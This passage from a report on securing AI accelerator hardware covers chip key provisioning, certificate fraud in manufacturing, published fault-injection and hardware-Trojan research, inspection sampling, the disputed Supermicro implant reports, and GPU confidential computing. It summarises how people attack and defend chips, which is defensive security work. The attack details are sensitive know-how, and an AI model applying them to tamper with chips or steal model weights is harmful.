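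The chip can also generate the number itself from electrical noise. In Caliptra, the tester only requests a secret. The chip's read-only code then draws 512 random bits and passes them to the fuse controller, and nobody outside the chip has to see them. Flashbots notes that Apple also generates keys for its Secure Enclave on the chip and burns them into fuses. The weak point is storage, because burned fuses are fairly large and a well-equipped laboratory may be able to read them under a microscope.

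Caliptra encrypts the secret with a key built into its hardware before burning it into fuses, but a whole class of chips shares this "obfuscation key". If a foundry found the key in the layout and a test house recorded the contents of the fuses, together they could recover the secrets of individual chips. OpenTitan's designers say they assume that the foundry and the test house don't collude, although they have considered some measures in case they do.

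A physical unclonable function (PUF) generates a key from the tiny differences between chips that no factory can avoid, so the chip doesn't have to store the key. For example, some memory cells tend to start as 1 when the power comes on, and others tend to start as 0. A few cells vary from one start to the next, so the chip needs error correction. A simple method would use three cells for each bit of the key and take the majority value. If the cells read 110 on Monday and 111 on Tuesday, the bit is 1 both times.

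Whether a physically unclonable function (PUF) protects its key from close physical examination depends on its type. Supporters claim that anyone who examines a PUF closely enough to learn its key will disturb the structure and destroy the key, but in 2013 researchers made a physical copy of one based on memory cells.

Flashbots prefers to combine on-chip noise with a physical unclonable function (PUF), and suggests generating the noise-based key only when the operator receives the chip. Earlier handlers would then have no key to copy. But the factory can't certify a key that doesn't exist yet, so the operator needs other evidence that the chip is genuine, such as a physical inspection.

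### How one secret becomes several keys

Caliptra mixes firmware hashes into its keys, a practice taken from DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. Each start-up stage passes only the mixed result to the next, so a bug in later firmware doesn't expose the root secret.

We can show this with the toy hash from the previous section, the remainder after division by 97. Suppose chip A has the factory secret 58 and chip B has 59. The owner has also burned a number into each chip, and we use 40 for both to keep the table small. The first step for chip A is to hash 58 followed by 40, which gives H(5840) = 20.

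| Ingredient | Value mixed in | Chip A | Chip A, second program altered | Chip B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory secret | | 58 | 58 | 59 |
| Owner's number | 40 | 20 | 20 | 23 |
| Hash of first program | 39 | 02 | 02 | 11 |
| Hash of second program | 56, or 57 if altered | 62 | 63 | 89 |

Chips A and B run the same firmware but end up with different values. An attacker who takes over the second program on chip A learns 62, but with a real one-way function they can't compute 02, 20 or 58 from it. The chip's hardware reads the factory secret at a full start, uses it once and clears it.

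The chip derives a key pair at each level, and each level's key signs a certificate for the next. The top one, the factory identity key, comes from the factory secret alone and has a certificate from the vendor. It signs the certificate for the owner identity key, which signs the certificate for the first firmware key.

The factory identity is permanent. Its certificate lasts until the end of the year 9999, and if the factory secret leaks, nobody can replace it. CHIPS Alliance added the owner's number for this reason. A thief at the test house who copied a chip's factory secret before delivery could calculate the factory identity key, but not the owner identity key, because the owner's number didn't exist yet.

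This works only if the owner is careful when the chip arrives. The thief could use the factory identity key to sign a false owner key and try to register it over the network. CHIPS Alliance tells owners not to rely on the factory signature alone when registering their key, and afterwards to reject any other owner key for that chip, even one with a valid factory signature. An owner with physical control of the machine can burn the number and register the key over a direct connection.

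The fuses have room for only 32 bytes of owner's numbers, so a second-hand buyer may find them full. If so, the chip still works, but without this extra protection. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* avoids this limit by putting the owner's secret in rewritable flash memory. When a chip changes hands, *Ownership Transfer* requires the old owner to wipe its secrets and sign a command that releases the chip.

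### Who can vouch for a false chip

To sign a certificate for a chip, the vendor needs the public half of the chip's factory identity key. The tester therefore gets a certificate request containing that public key from the chip and forwards it to a hardware security module (HSM), a sealed device that stores the vendor's signing key and signs with it internally. The HSM signs the certificate, and the tester moves the chip into production.

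Fraud is possible because the tester sits between the chip and the HSM. CHIPS Alliance warns that with the first version of Caliptra, someone in the supply chain could send the HSM their own request. They would receive a genuine certificate for a key on their laptop, and the laptop could then answer attestation challenges as if it were an accelerator. Newer versions attach an HMAC, a hash that depends on a secret key, to the request. The HSM refuses requests without a valid HMAC, so a fraudster at the test house now has to obtain that key as well.

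Nothing on the chip can prevent fraud by whoever controls the HSM. The company that controls it, or a thief or government with power over that company, can certify any key. Flashbots makes the same point about attestation services, the servers that tell customers whether a machine's key is genuine. Customers have to assume that the service doesn't issue false certificates.

A large buyer can certify its chips itself. If a vendor builds chips for a single customer, it can ship them without certificates and send the certificate requests to that customer securely. The customer then certifies only the chips that arrive. A company that buys a few hundred accelerators on the open market has to accept the vendor's certificates.

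Both Caliptra documents on manufacturing leave factory security to others. CHIPS Alliance calls operational security during manufacturing critical but out of scope. Its guide recommends an isolated factory network for the HSM, but nothing in the guide is binding. A chip maker can therefore use Caliptra as designed and still run its certificate requests through a poorly guarded computer on the factory floor.

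### Can the extra 300 pass as genuine?

Suppose the foundry employee with the 300 extra accelerators now has an accomplice at the test house. The accomplice uses the shared token to unlock the extra chips and burns their fuses just as for the other 10,000, so the extra chips become physically indistinguishable from the rest.

The extra chips still need certificates. If the AI company controls the HSM and lets it sign exactly 10,000 certificates, the accomplice cannot get 300 more just by asking. But the accomplice could report 300 working, certified chips as broken and request replacements. The company would then have issued 10,300 certificates, and the 300 chips falsely reported broken could be sold with valid ones. To prevent this, the company has to revoke the certificate of every chip reported broken and account for the chip itself, for example by requiring the test house to return it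 in the scrap state, which anyone can confirm through the lifecycle port.

Serial numbers help with this accounting. OpenTitan gives each chip a unique 256-bit identifier early in manufacture, often while it is still part of a wafer, and factories use it to track the chip from then on. If the records show 10,300 identifiers at wafer test and 10,000 at delivery, someone should be able to account for the other 300 chips.

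Cloning would avoid the need for new certificates. The accomplice could copy the secret and certificate of genuine chip number 4,217 into one of the extras. Key injection makes this easy for a dishonest factory, which knows the secret and can burn it into two chips. The attack is much harder when the chip generates its own secret. In CHIPS Alliance's subsystem, only the security core can program the fuses that hold the secret, so a tester cannot directly write a chosen value. The company would notice two chips with the identity of number 4,217 in the same cluster, but probably not if the clone went to a buyer on another continent.

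None of these checks stops an activated extra chip from computing. A buyer who wants cheap computing power and doesn't ask for attestation can use all 300. The certificates protect only those who check them. If the AI company checks them, the 300 chips shouldn't get into its own cluster as unexplained spare parts.

### Chip 4,217 goes back for repair

The genuine chip number 4,217 starts crashing some months after it enters service, and the operator removes it from the training job. The maker's engineers first try a signed debug unlock in the data centre. The unlock clears the chip's root secrets from its registers, and the engineers examine the circuits that their access level opens. A full restart then restores the chip's identity.

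If this doesn't reveal the fault, the chip goes to the maker's laboratory, where someone puts it into the return state using a token and the signal on the pin. In OpenTitan, each chip has its own return token, so a stolen token opens only one chip. The maker holds these tokens, and a list of all 10,000 would be valuable to a thief.

OpenTitan tries to stop the maker from abusing this power. Before the chip changes state, its hardware erases everything the owner stored in flash memory and confirms the erasure. The chip also derives its keys partly from its lifecycle state, so its keys in the return state differ from those it had in production. This means the maker can't decrypt the owner's old data or impersonate the owner's machine.

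A chip cannot leave the return state, so number 4,217 will never work in the cluster again. The operator gets a different accelerator, with its own secret and certificate, and has to enrol it from the beginning. If the fault is elsewhere on the board, such as a failed voltage regulator, a repairer can fix it while the chip stays in the production state.

The owner's number no longer protects a chip once it leaves the building. Someone at the laboratory, or on the way there, could use specialist equipment to read both the factory secret and the owner's number from the fuses. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that its design doesn't defend against this. The thief could then answer attestation challenges as number 4,217. Caliptra has no built-in service for revoking the owner certificate, so the operator needs to keep a list of accepted owner certificates and remove a chip's certificate on the day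 it leaves. Moving the chip to scrap after the analysis erases the secrets in the fuses by burning the remaining bits, but the laboratory could already have read them.

### Attacks that defeated the locks

The lock on a debug port depends on the chip reading its fuses correctly at start-up. The voltage disturbances that can defeat a signature check can also defeat this step. Researchers have published several successful attacks of this kind, known as fault injection.

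In June 2020, a researcher known as LimitedResults reopened the locked debug port of the nRF52840, a small wireless chip from Nordic Semiconductor. Nordic acknowledged the problem and later released revised chips with a stronger lock.

Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip for cars and embedded devices, contains a start-up program for the manufacturer's own testing. Fuses disable this program in every product sold, but in 2021 a team from the Technical University of Berlin reported getting it running again and extracting keys that protect later stages of start-up. A software update can't remove this weakness from existing chips.

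That same year, researchers at the university ran their own code on the security processor inside three generations of AMD's EPYC server processors. They extracted secrets from which AMD's attestation keys are derived. An attacker with a key from one processor could forge attestation for a machine they had never touched. After a related attack in 2023, AMD replied that its processors' protections typically don't cover physical attacks, and that it was working on new hardware defences for future products.

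In August 2024, Raspberry Pi offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from its RP2350 microcontroller, which had secure boot, a disabled debug port and circuits to detect voltage disturbances. Several people succeeded. One of them, Aedan Cullen, re-enabled processor cores and debug access that the chip's fuses were supposed to have disabled permanently. The company published the results in January 2025 and announced a corrected chip that July.

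None of these chips is an AI accelerator, and the small ones are cheap enough for a researcher to destroy dozens. EPYC is a much closer comparison because many AI servers use it as their main processor. The damage from a stolen EPYC key depends on the verifier. A verifier that accepts any processor with a valid AMD certificate will also accept the stolen key, but an operator with a list of its own 10,000 chips can reject a key from any other chip.

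If a single bit meant "locked", a disturbance that flipped it could open the debug port. OpenTitan's lifecycle controller therefore spreads such signals over several bits, and an invalid state sends the chip into a condition like scrap, according to OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces*. CHIPS Alliance also recommends that chip makers connect any voltage and clock monitors to the controller so that it can react to an anomaly. The threat model for the Caliptra core excludes attackers who open the chip's package, even though a laboratory that receives returned chips has the time and equipment to do so.

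### Should makers lock chips for good?

OpenTitan and Caliptra share a lifecycle controller but differ on whether to allow temporary debug access once a chip is in production. OpenTitan does not allow it. Its designers considered an unlock with a challenge, a time limit and a limit on restarts, but decided that it was still too dangerous. They also offer a production-end state, from which the chip can never enter the return state. This prevents the maker from regaining full debug access to the chip, and also stops any thief or government that later obtains the maker's tokens. Caliptra's designers added the signed unlock that OpenTitan had ruled out, and it works even in the production-end state.

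The two positions suit different products. OpenTitan is a design for small security chips, and an owner can usually throw away a broken one. An accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, and thousands of others may have the same fault. Engineers who can't look inside the chip may never find the cause of silent data corruption or be able to tell an ordinary defect from sabotage.

Permanent locking also hinders independent inspection. The buyer of a locked chip can examine it under a microscope, but this is not yet a substitute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists matching a scanned chip to its design as an open research problem. Flashbots notes that makers rarely publish the layouts an inspector would need for comparison. Caliptra's signed unlock doesn't solve this by itself, because the inspector needs a signature from the vendor, who may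 be the party under suspicion.

The eight debug levels offer a partial solution. A buyer with enough influence could have the vendor reserve one level for a laboratory of the buyer's choice and burn the hash of that laboratory's key into the chip at the factory. The laboratory's key would then be another target for theft. The buyer would also have to negotiate this before production, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that AI developers can influence accelerator hardware only if they approach vendors years ahead, while the design can still change.

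As another compromise, the buyer could put a random sample of 100 of the 10,000 delivered accelerators into the return state for a full examination and lock the rest permanently, sacrificing 1% of the order. If 300 of the 10,000 were altered, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The method assumes that the laboratory would recognize an alteration. It also works badly against a careful saboteur, because if only three chips were altered, the sample would miss all of them about 97% of the time.

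Caliptra's signed unlock seems the better choice for accelerators, as long as the chip also clears its main memory and the operator checks for the debug flag. Permanent locking suits chips that guard the most valuable keys, such as the chips inside an HSM, where the owner would rather destroy a faulty part than let anyone examine it.

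## Can a buyer tell whether a chip or server was altered?

A chip can pass every check described so far and still contain a circuit that its designer did not include. Secure boot and attestation check firmware, which a chip can hash because it is a string of bits, but nobody can hash a circuit this way. If a foundry hides an extra circuit in an accelerator, the accelerator still loads the genuine firmware, records the correct hashes and signs them with its own key. In the earlier toy start-up example, the altered chip's register would also end at 38.

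Changing the inside of a chip requires access to the design files or the foundry. But a worker at an assembly plant or warehouse could solder an extra part onto a board, and a supplier could deliver a counterfeit or some other component the buyer didn't order.

Attestation works best against counterfeits, because a fake accelerator has no certified key. Surplus genuine chips, like the 300 extras, are harder to catch. But flash chips and voltage regulators usually have no key to check. In 2020 the Finnish security company F-Secure examined two counterfeit Cisco network switches. Their owner had noticed the fakes only because a software update stopped them working. The counterfeiters had bypassed Cisco's secure boot so that their copies would run Cisco's software. F-Secure found no backdoor, so the counterfeiters' motive was probably money.

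### Trojans that testing misses

A foundry makes transistors by adding traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon. The type of dopant determines how each region conducts. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that using the wrong dopant in a few places makes an inverter, which should output the opposite of its input, always output 1. The wiring and the outlines of the transistors stay the same, so an inspector who compares ordinary microscope images with the layout sees nothing wrong.

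They applied this to the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator feeds two random 128-bit values into a cipher, and computers use its output to make secret keys. The Trojan fixes one value and all but 32 bits of the other. This leaves only about 4.3 billion possible outputs, which an attacker trying a million per second could exhaust in 72 minutes. The output still passes NIST's statistical tests because the cipher scrambles it thoroughly. The generator's self-test compares only a short checksum, and the attacker can choose the fixed bits so that the checksum matches. The researchers didn't build an altered Intel processor, and they noted that every known hardware Trojan at the time came from academic research.

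A dopant Trojan can only change circuits that already exist, which makes it hard to add a good trigger. Without one, the Trojan is always active, and testers have a better chance of noticing its effects. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) solved this problem in *A2* with a trigger that can be as small as one logic gate (one of the small circuits that make up a processor). They assumed an attacker at the foundry who has only the finished layout and can't move anything in it, so the Trojan has to fit into a gap in the layout.

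The trigger is a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches, a small capacitor shares its charge with a larger one, and the larger one's voltage rises by

$$\Delta V = \frac{C_{unit}\,(V_{DD} - V_0)}{C_{unit} + C_{main}}$$

Here $C_{unit}$ and $C_{main}$ are the sizes of the small and large capacitors, $V_{DD}$ is the supply voltage and $V_0$ is the voltage before the step. Suppose the large capacitor is nine times the size of the small one, the supply is 1 volt and the Trojan fires at 0.5 volts. The voltage rises from 0 to 0.10, then to 0.19, and passes 0.5 at the seventh switch. If the wire switches so slowly that a fifth of the charge leaks away between switches, the voltage levels off at about 0.36 and the Trojan never fires.

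When the Trojan fires, it sets the bit that records whether a program has full control of the processor. Yang and colleagues had an open-source processor manufactured with this Trojan because no existing tool could simulate the whole attack. An ordinary program gained full control by making the trigger wire switch rapidly. A range of standard test programs didn't set the Trojan off.

Testing every possible input isn't realistic either. If a Trojan waits for one particular 64-bit number, a tester checking a billion numbers per second would need about 585 years to try them all. But the A2 Trojan adds an object to a gap that should be empty, so someone who inspects the chip itself might find it.

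### Comparing a chip with its design file

In 2023 Puschner, Moos and colleagues published the main public test of this idea, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They used chips from four manufacturing generations, which the industry names in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. Such chips consist largely of standard cells, which are small, ready-made circuits that designers place in rows.

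*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes a search for differences between four chips and their design files. The team couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead, and his colleagues looked for mismatches without knowing what he had changed or where. They ground and etched the chips down to the lowest layers, took several thousand images with an electron microscope and used software to compare the cells one by one. They found 37 of the 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. All three missed changes were on the 28 nm chip, the newest of the four.

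Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. Their software uses the positions of the vias, vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots. The table covers the 24 changes, six on each chip, in which Moos had swapped one standard cell for another.

| Chip | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
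|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method finds every swap, though on the 65 nm chip it mistakes thousands of bright specks for vias. But the swaps in the 2023 test were random, and a real attacker would choose them carefully, so Dorschel and colleagues looked for pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns. They found five such pairs at 28 nm, one each at 90 nm and 40 nm, and a near match at 65 nm. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. For example, some 28 nm buffers, which pass their input on unchanged, have the same via pattern as inverters, which flip it.

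Suppose a wire carries a 1 when a program lacks permission, and an inverter turns this into a 0 that blocks access. If someone at the foundry swaps the inverter for a buffer, the signal stays at 1 and the program gets access. Dorschel and colleagues designed a Trojan like this for Ibex, another open-source processor. Two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, gave every program full privileges. They didn't manufacture it, and anyone who tested whether the processor refuses a forbidden request would detect a Trojan that is always active. A version that stayed inactive until triggered would need many more swaps.

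The chip's designer can defend against these swaps by avoiding all nine cell types in the five 28 nm pairs. An attacker can still insert one of them, but it will no longer look like any cell in the design, so the swap shows up in the images. For the 28 nm processor, this increased area by only 0.013% and power by only 0.022%. A buyer can only ask the designer to do this, though, and it doesn't help against dopant changes. Researchers have made those visible with special microscopy, but Dorschel and colleagues expect using it across a whole chip to be costly and difficult.

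No public experiment of this kind covers leading accelerators, which are several generations newer than 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to tell apart, but they base this on a single 28 nm cell library. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2024) describes a contest in which some teams hid Trojans in modern chip layouts and others hardened the layouts. It concludes that defences urgently need to improve.

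Chip size is also a problem. The 2023 test produced about one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. At that rate, testing an accelerator with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms. An analyst who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 2,800 hours per chip.

The inspector also needs something to compare the chip with. Comparing several chips with each other reveals any that differ, but Flashbots points out that this fails if all of them have the same Trojan. Comparing the chip with its layout would solve this problem, but foundries' confidentiality agreements prevent designers from publishing layouts. The most advanced process that Flashbots found with openly published design data was 130 nm. Nvidia and cloud companies that design their own chips could therefore check those chips against the layouts, but ordinary customers can't.

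AI may help earlier, when engineers check the design. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used language models to check one module of NVDLA, an accelerator design that Nvidia has made public. The models listed what the module should protect, described possible attacks and wrote tests. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. This may be harmless if another part of the chip does the checking. Hasan and colleagues insist that engineers confirm such results by simulation and formal proof. The method could help a chip designer examine the ready-made blocks it licenses from other firms, but it can't detect anything the foundry does afterwards.

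### The reported implants in Supermicro servers

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published *The Big Hack*, the best-known claim that someone had added a part to server boards. It reported that a Chinese military unit had arranged for chips to be added to Supermicro motherboards at subcontractors' factories in China. The chips were supposedly not much bigger than a grain of rice, connected to the management controller and able to let attackers change how the server ran. According to the article, the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources in government and the companies.

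Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in any server. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. That December, Supermicro announced that an outside investigations firm had tested a sample of its boards, including the type described in the article, and found no malicious hardware.

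Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with *The Long Hack*, for which it interviewed more than 50 people. The article described two episodes that involved malicious code but no extra hardware: altered start-up code on Pentagon servers in 2010, and a break-in at Intel in 2014 that came through a Supermicro update. It also described FBI warnings to several companies about added chips. One source, Mukul Kumar, a former security chief at the chip company Altera, spoke on the record about such a warning, saying he had heard about an extra chip at a briefing in 2015. Supermicro again rejected the allegations.

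Bloomberg has not retracted either article, but the implants remain an unproven allegation on the public evidence. Eight years after the first article, nobody has publicly produced an altered board, an X-ray of one or the code that the chips supposedly ran, and no independent laboratory has reported examining one. The audit doesn't rule them out, because Supermicro commissioned it and a sample can easily miss a few altered boards. The denials are some evidence against the allegation, since listed companies can face legal action for misleading investors.

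The attack is feasible. In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small device that altered firmware as it passed from flash memory to a Supermicro management controller. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 show US National Security Agency staff opening parcels of network equipment and fitting implants before sending them on to customers.

Secure boot gives a server some protection against a device like Hudson's. If the controller copies the firmware into its own internal memory, checks the signature there and runs only that copy, the altered firmware fails the check. An implant on a network connection or a debug port doesn't need to change any firmware, so the buyer has to find it by inspecting the board.

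### How many servers should the buyer inspect?

A buyer can take a random sample of servers, as with the 100 accelerators sacrificed in the earlier example. If a fraction p of a large fleet is altered and the buyer inspects n servers, the chance of finding at least one altered server is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If an attacker alters 1% of the servers, a buyer who inspects 299 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹) of picking at least one altered server. The next table shows how that chance falls in a fleet of 10,000 when the attacker alters fewer servers.

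| Altered servers | Chance that a sample of 299 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

If one server in a fleet of 10,000 has been altered, the buyer would have to inspect 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. If each inspection destroys the server, only 500 would be left.

If the inspector notices only half of the altered servers, the buyer needs 598 inspections instead of 299 for the same 95% chance of finding one when 1% of servers are altered. Even that number is optimistic, because it depends on the inspector's misses being independent of each other. If every altered chip contains the same hard-to-see swap, an inspector who misses it in one chip will miss it in the others too.

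The best sample size depends on where the attacker works. A foundry normally prints every chip of a design from the same set of masks, so a change to the layout file gets into all 10,000 accelerators. The buyer can find the change by dissecting one of them, if the inspector has the layout and the change is visible. A worker who solders an extra part onto one board leaves the other 9,999 untouched, so sampling is nearly useless against this attack.

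A spy who wants the weights may need to alter only one server, since each server in a training run holds at least part of the model and many hold all of it. If the crate has the customer's name on it, the spy also has a good chance of picking a server that will reach the right customer. An AI developer can make this harder by buying through an intermediary or by choosing servers at random from a distributor's stock. For a few especially sensitive jobs, such as storing keys, it can also pick the machines at random after delivery. But that last step does little to protect a training run that uses all 10,000 servers, because the altered one is certain to be among them.

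Checking every server with a quick method that leaves it intact is usually better than examining a small sample thoroughly. Suppose an X-ray of the board reveals an added part 70% of the time. If one of 10,000 servers has been altered, X-raying them all gives the buyer a 70% chance of finding it, compared with 3% for a perfect examination of 299. But if the X-ray also wrongly flags 1% of the unaltered servers, for instance because the assembler switched to another brand of capacitor, someone has to examine about 100 good servers by hand.

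### Apple's pictures and the SL5 acceptance tests

Apple checks every machine in Private Cloud Compute, the servers on which it runs AI models for users of its devices. In its 2024 description of the system, Apple says it inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch. Apple checks the server again when it reaches the data centre. Several teams compare records from independent sources, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Users' devices send data only to servers that have a certificate, which a server gets only after these checks.

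Apple's imaging is the best way so far to detect a single altered board. Apple designs these servers, so it knows what belongs on them. A developer that buys from Supermicro or Dell would need reference images from the manufacturer, which is one of the companies it is trying to check. Apple's images probably wouldn't reveal a changed circuit inside a chip. According to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray methods that leave the chip intact have needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, to show enough detail. The images also show the server as it was before sealing, so they are outdated once a repairer changes a board.

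In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose that the buyer test a sample of the accelerators before accepting a delivery, to see whether their security features work. Each accelerator should keep the server's main processor out of its protected memory, produce valid attestation reports and refuse unsigned firmware. These tests would catch an accelerator model whose memory isolation doesn't work as advertised, or a batch that left the factory with its signature checks turned off. They wouldn't catch the A2 Trojan, which does nothing until the right program runs. The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

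Thiergart and colleagues concede that an attacker who can modify the chip during manufacture can install backdoors that bypass every other protection. Acceptance tests and board inspection do little against that attacker, so the buyer has to care about which factory made the chip.

### Trusted foundries and different suppliers

The US Department of Defense has run a Trusted Foundry programme since 2004. It accredits factories whose staff and procedures meet its security requirements, which makes it harder for a rogue employee to alter a layout. According to the SL5 draft, private companies can use the programme only if they are working on a government contract. Its factories have also lagged behind the leading edge. GlobalFoundries, for many years its main source of advanced chips, stopped developing 7 nm and smaller processes in 2018, while TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 on a 5 nm-class process.

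The American government is trying to close this gap. In 2024 it awarded Intel up to $3 billion to expand trusted production of leading-edge chips for defence. In 2025 TSMC began making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in Arizona. Moving production to Arizona changes which government can pressure the factory and who can enter it, but TSMC still receives the layout file. Even a trustworthy foundry would manufacture a Trojan that someone had already hidden in the design.

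A developer could instead buy from several suppliers that are unlikely to share a flaw or a spy. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this for critical components where feasible, with other precautions where the market offers too little choice. Using several suppliers protects better against sabotage than against theft. Suppose each of two suppliers has an independent 5% chance of delivering compromised accelerators. The chance that both do is only 0.25%, so the developer can probably continue on one type if it has to stop using the other. But if both types hold the model's weights, a thief needs only one of them, and the chance that at least one is compromised rises to almost 10%.

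The developer could also run the same training step on two different types of accelerator and compare the results, since a Trojan in one is unlikely to produce the same error in the other. But unaltered chips of different types can also produce different results, because they add numbers in different orders and round along the way. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 when added from left to right, but 1.01 when the two small numbers are added first. The developer has to allow for such differences, and a careful saboteur could keep the Trojan's errors within that allowance.

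In practice, buyers have few suppliers to choose from. Outside China, a developer that wants leading accelerators can choose among Nvidia, AMD and a few cloud companies with their own designs, such as Google and Amazon. Switching means rewriting and retuning much of the training software. TSMC manufactures the main accelerators of all four companies, and nearly all the fast memory beside them comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Splitting an order between Nvidia and AMD therefore reduces a buyer's exposure to a dishonest designer, but not to an attacker inside TSMC.

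One advantage of having few suppliers is that a narrow supply chain is easier to monitor, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues. The paper considers governments that want to track AI chips, but a group of large buyers could also benefit by demanding controls on layout files and independent inspectors at one foundry instead of twenty. A single developer probably couldn't get TSMC to agree to this, but Nvidia or the US government might.

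## Can a data-centre operator be kept out of the machines it runs?

Even a buyer who has inspected every board needs somewhere to house the servers. Many AI developers rent their servers from a cloud provider, whose staff manage the network, restart crashed machines and have physical access to the hardware. Confidential computing tries to let those staff run a machine without being able to read the data it is processing. It works fairly well against an administrator who has only software access, but researchers have publicly defeated it using physical access and cheap equipment.

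### What the operator can normally read

Cloud customers often get a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a physical one (the host). The operator controls the hypervisor, the program that creates the virtual machines and divides the host's memory between them. The hypervisor can normally read every virtual machine's memory, which it must do for routine jobs such as moving a customer to another host before maintenance. An administrator can use the same function to save a customer's memory to a file, then search it for keys or model weights.

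Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent this, because the virtual machine keeps the disk's key in memory while it runs. Encrypted network connections end inside the virtual machine, so their contents are in memory too. The weights then travel to the GPU over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-on cards, where the Hermes attackers made their recording.

An operator can also replace the customer's software before start-up or alter training data in memory. Guo and Tomlinson place identity management, auditing and system monitoring in the data centre's management zone, so an administrator with enough rights there might be able to edit the record of their own actions.

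### Sealing a virtual machine

Intel and AMD sell server processors that can protect a virtual machine from the hypervisor that runs it, using features called TDX (Intel) and SEV-SNP (AMD). The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has, and stops other software on the host from reading or changing that memory. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine, and is one type of trusted execution environment (TEE).

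For AI the protection has to include the GPU as well. A developer that wants to train a model on a rented server might proceed like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and training data on its own premises and uploads them. It keeps the data key on a key server that it controls.
2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine from the developer's software image. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and records a hash of the image.
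3. The GPU starts in confidential mode. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a session key. The operator can see their messages but can't work out the key from them.
4. The key server asks for remote attestation. The processor signs a report on the virtual machine, and the GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings.
5. If both reports pass, the key server sends the data key, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can open it.
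6. The virtual machine decrypts the data. Before sending anything to the GPU, it encrypts it again with the session key.
7. When the job ends, the hardware destroys the session keys and clears the GPU.

The protection works only if the developer withholds the data key until both reports have passed. Otherwise the operator could start an ordinary virtual machine, collect the key and read the data.

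The GPU can't access the virtual machine's protected memory, so the driver puts an encrypted copy of each transfer in a shared area, called a bounce buffer, for the GPU to fetch. The operator can read the bounce buffer, but it contains only encrypted data.

Even with encryption, an observer could tell when a block of data was repeated if it always looked the same on the link. Both ends therefore keep a counter and mix it into the key. In a toy cipher with a key of 31, the sender adds 31 times the counter to the message and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The message 42 becomes 73 the first time and 7 the second time. If an attacker records the 73 and sends it again as the third message, the receiver subtracts 93, again keeping the remainder, and gets 77 instead of 42. The real method, AES-GCM, also attaches a tag computed with the key, so the receiver detects the error and rejects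 the message.

The protection does not cover weaknesses inside the virtual machine. If the developer's own image contains a remote login with a weak password, a thief can use it, and both reports will pass because the image is the one the developer approved.

### What Nvidia protects and what it excludes

Nvidia describes its version in Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The H100 is a Hopper GPU, and the B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell. Both generations need a host processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV. The virtual machine encrypts everything it exchanges with the GPU over PCIe.

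An Nvidia Hopper server can give all eight of its GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, but the traffic on the links between them, called NVLink, stays unencrypted. Someone who could tap those links would see parts of the model. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts this traffic.

A feature described in a white paper may take a while to reach customers. The white paper dates from August 2025, but Nvidia's release notes from that month listed only single-GPU confidential modes for Blackwell (Nvidia, 2025). The eight-GPU mode evidently arrived later, since researchers had measured it by June 2026.

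In confidential mode the GPU also blocks or limits some of the other kinds of access that administrators normally have. It disables the JTAG debug port and lets the baseboard management controller read only general health information, such as the card's temperature. It turns off the performance counters because an observer could use them to infer what a program is doing. A developer who needs the counters can choose a development mode that turns them back on but keeps the encryption.

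Nertney and Mandakolathur count software attacks, replayed data, rollback to old software and "basic physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia tries to stop. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. An operator can therefore delay a training run by cutting the power or the network, though it shouldn't be able to read or secretly change the run. It can also see how many GPUs the customer uses, when they are busy and how much data enters and leaves.

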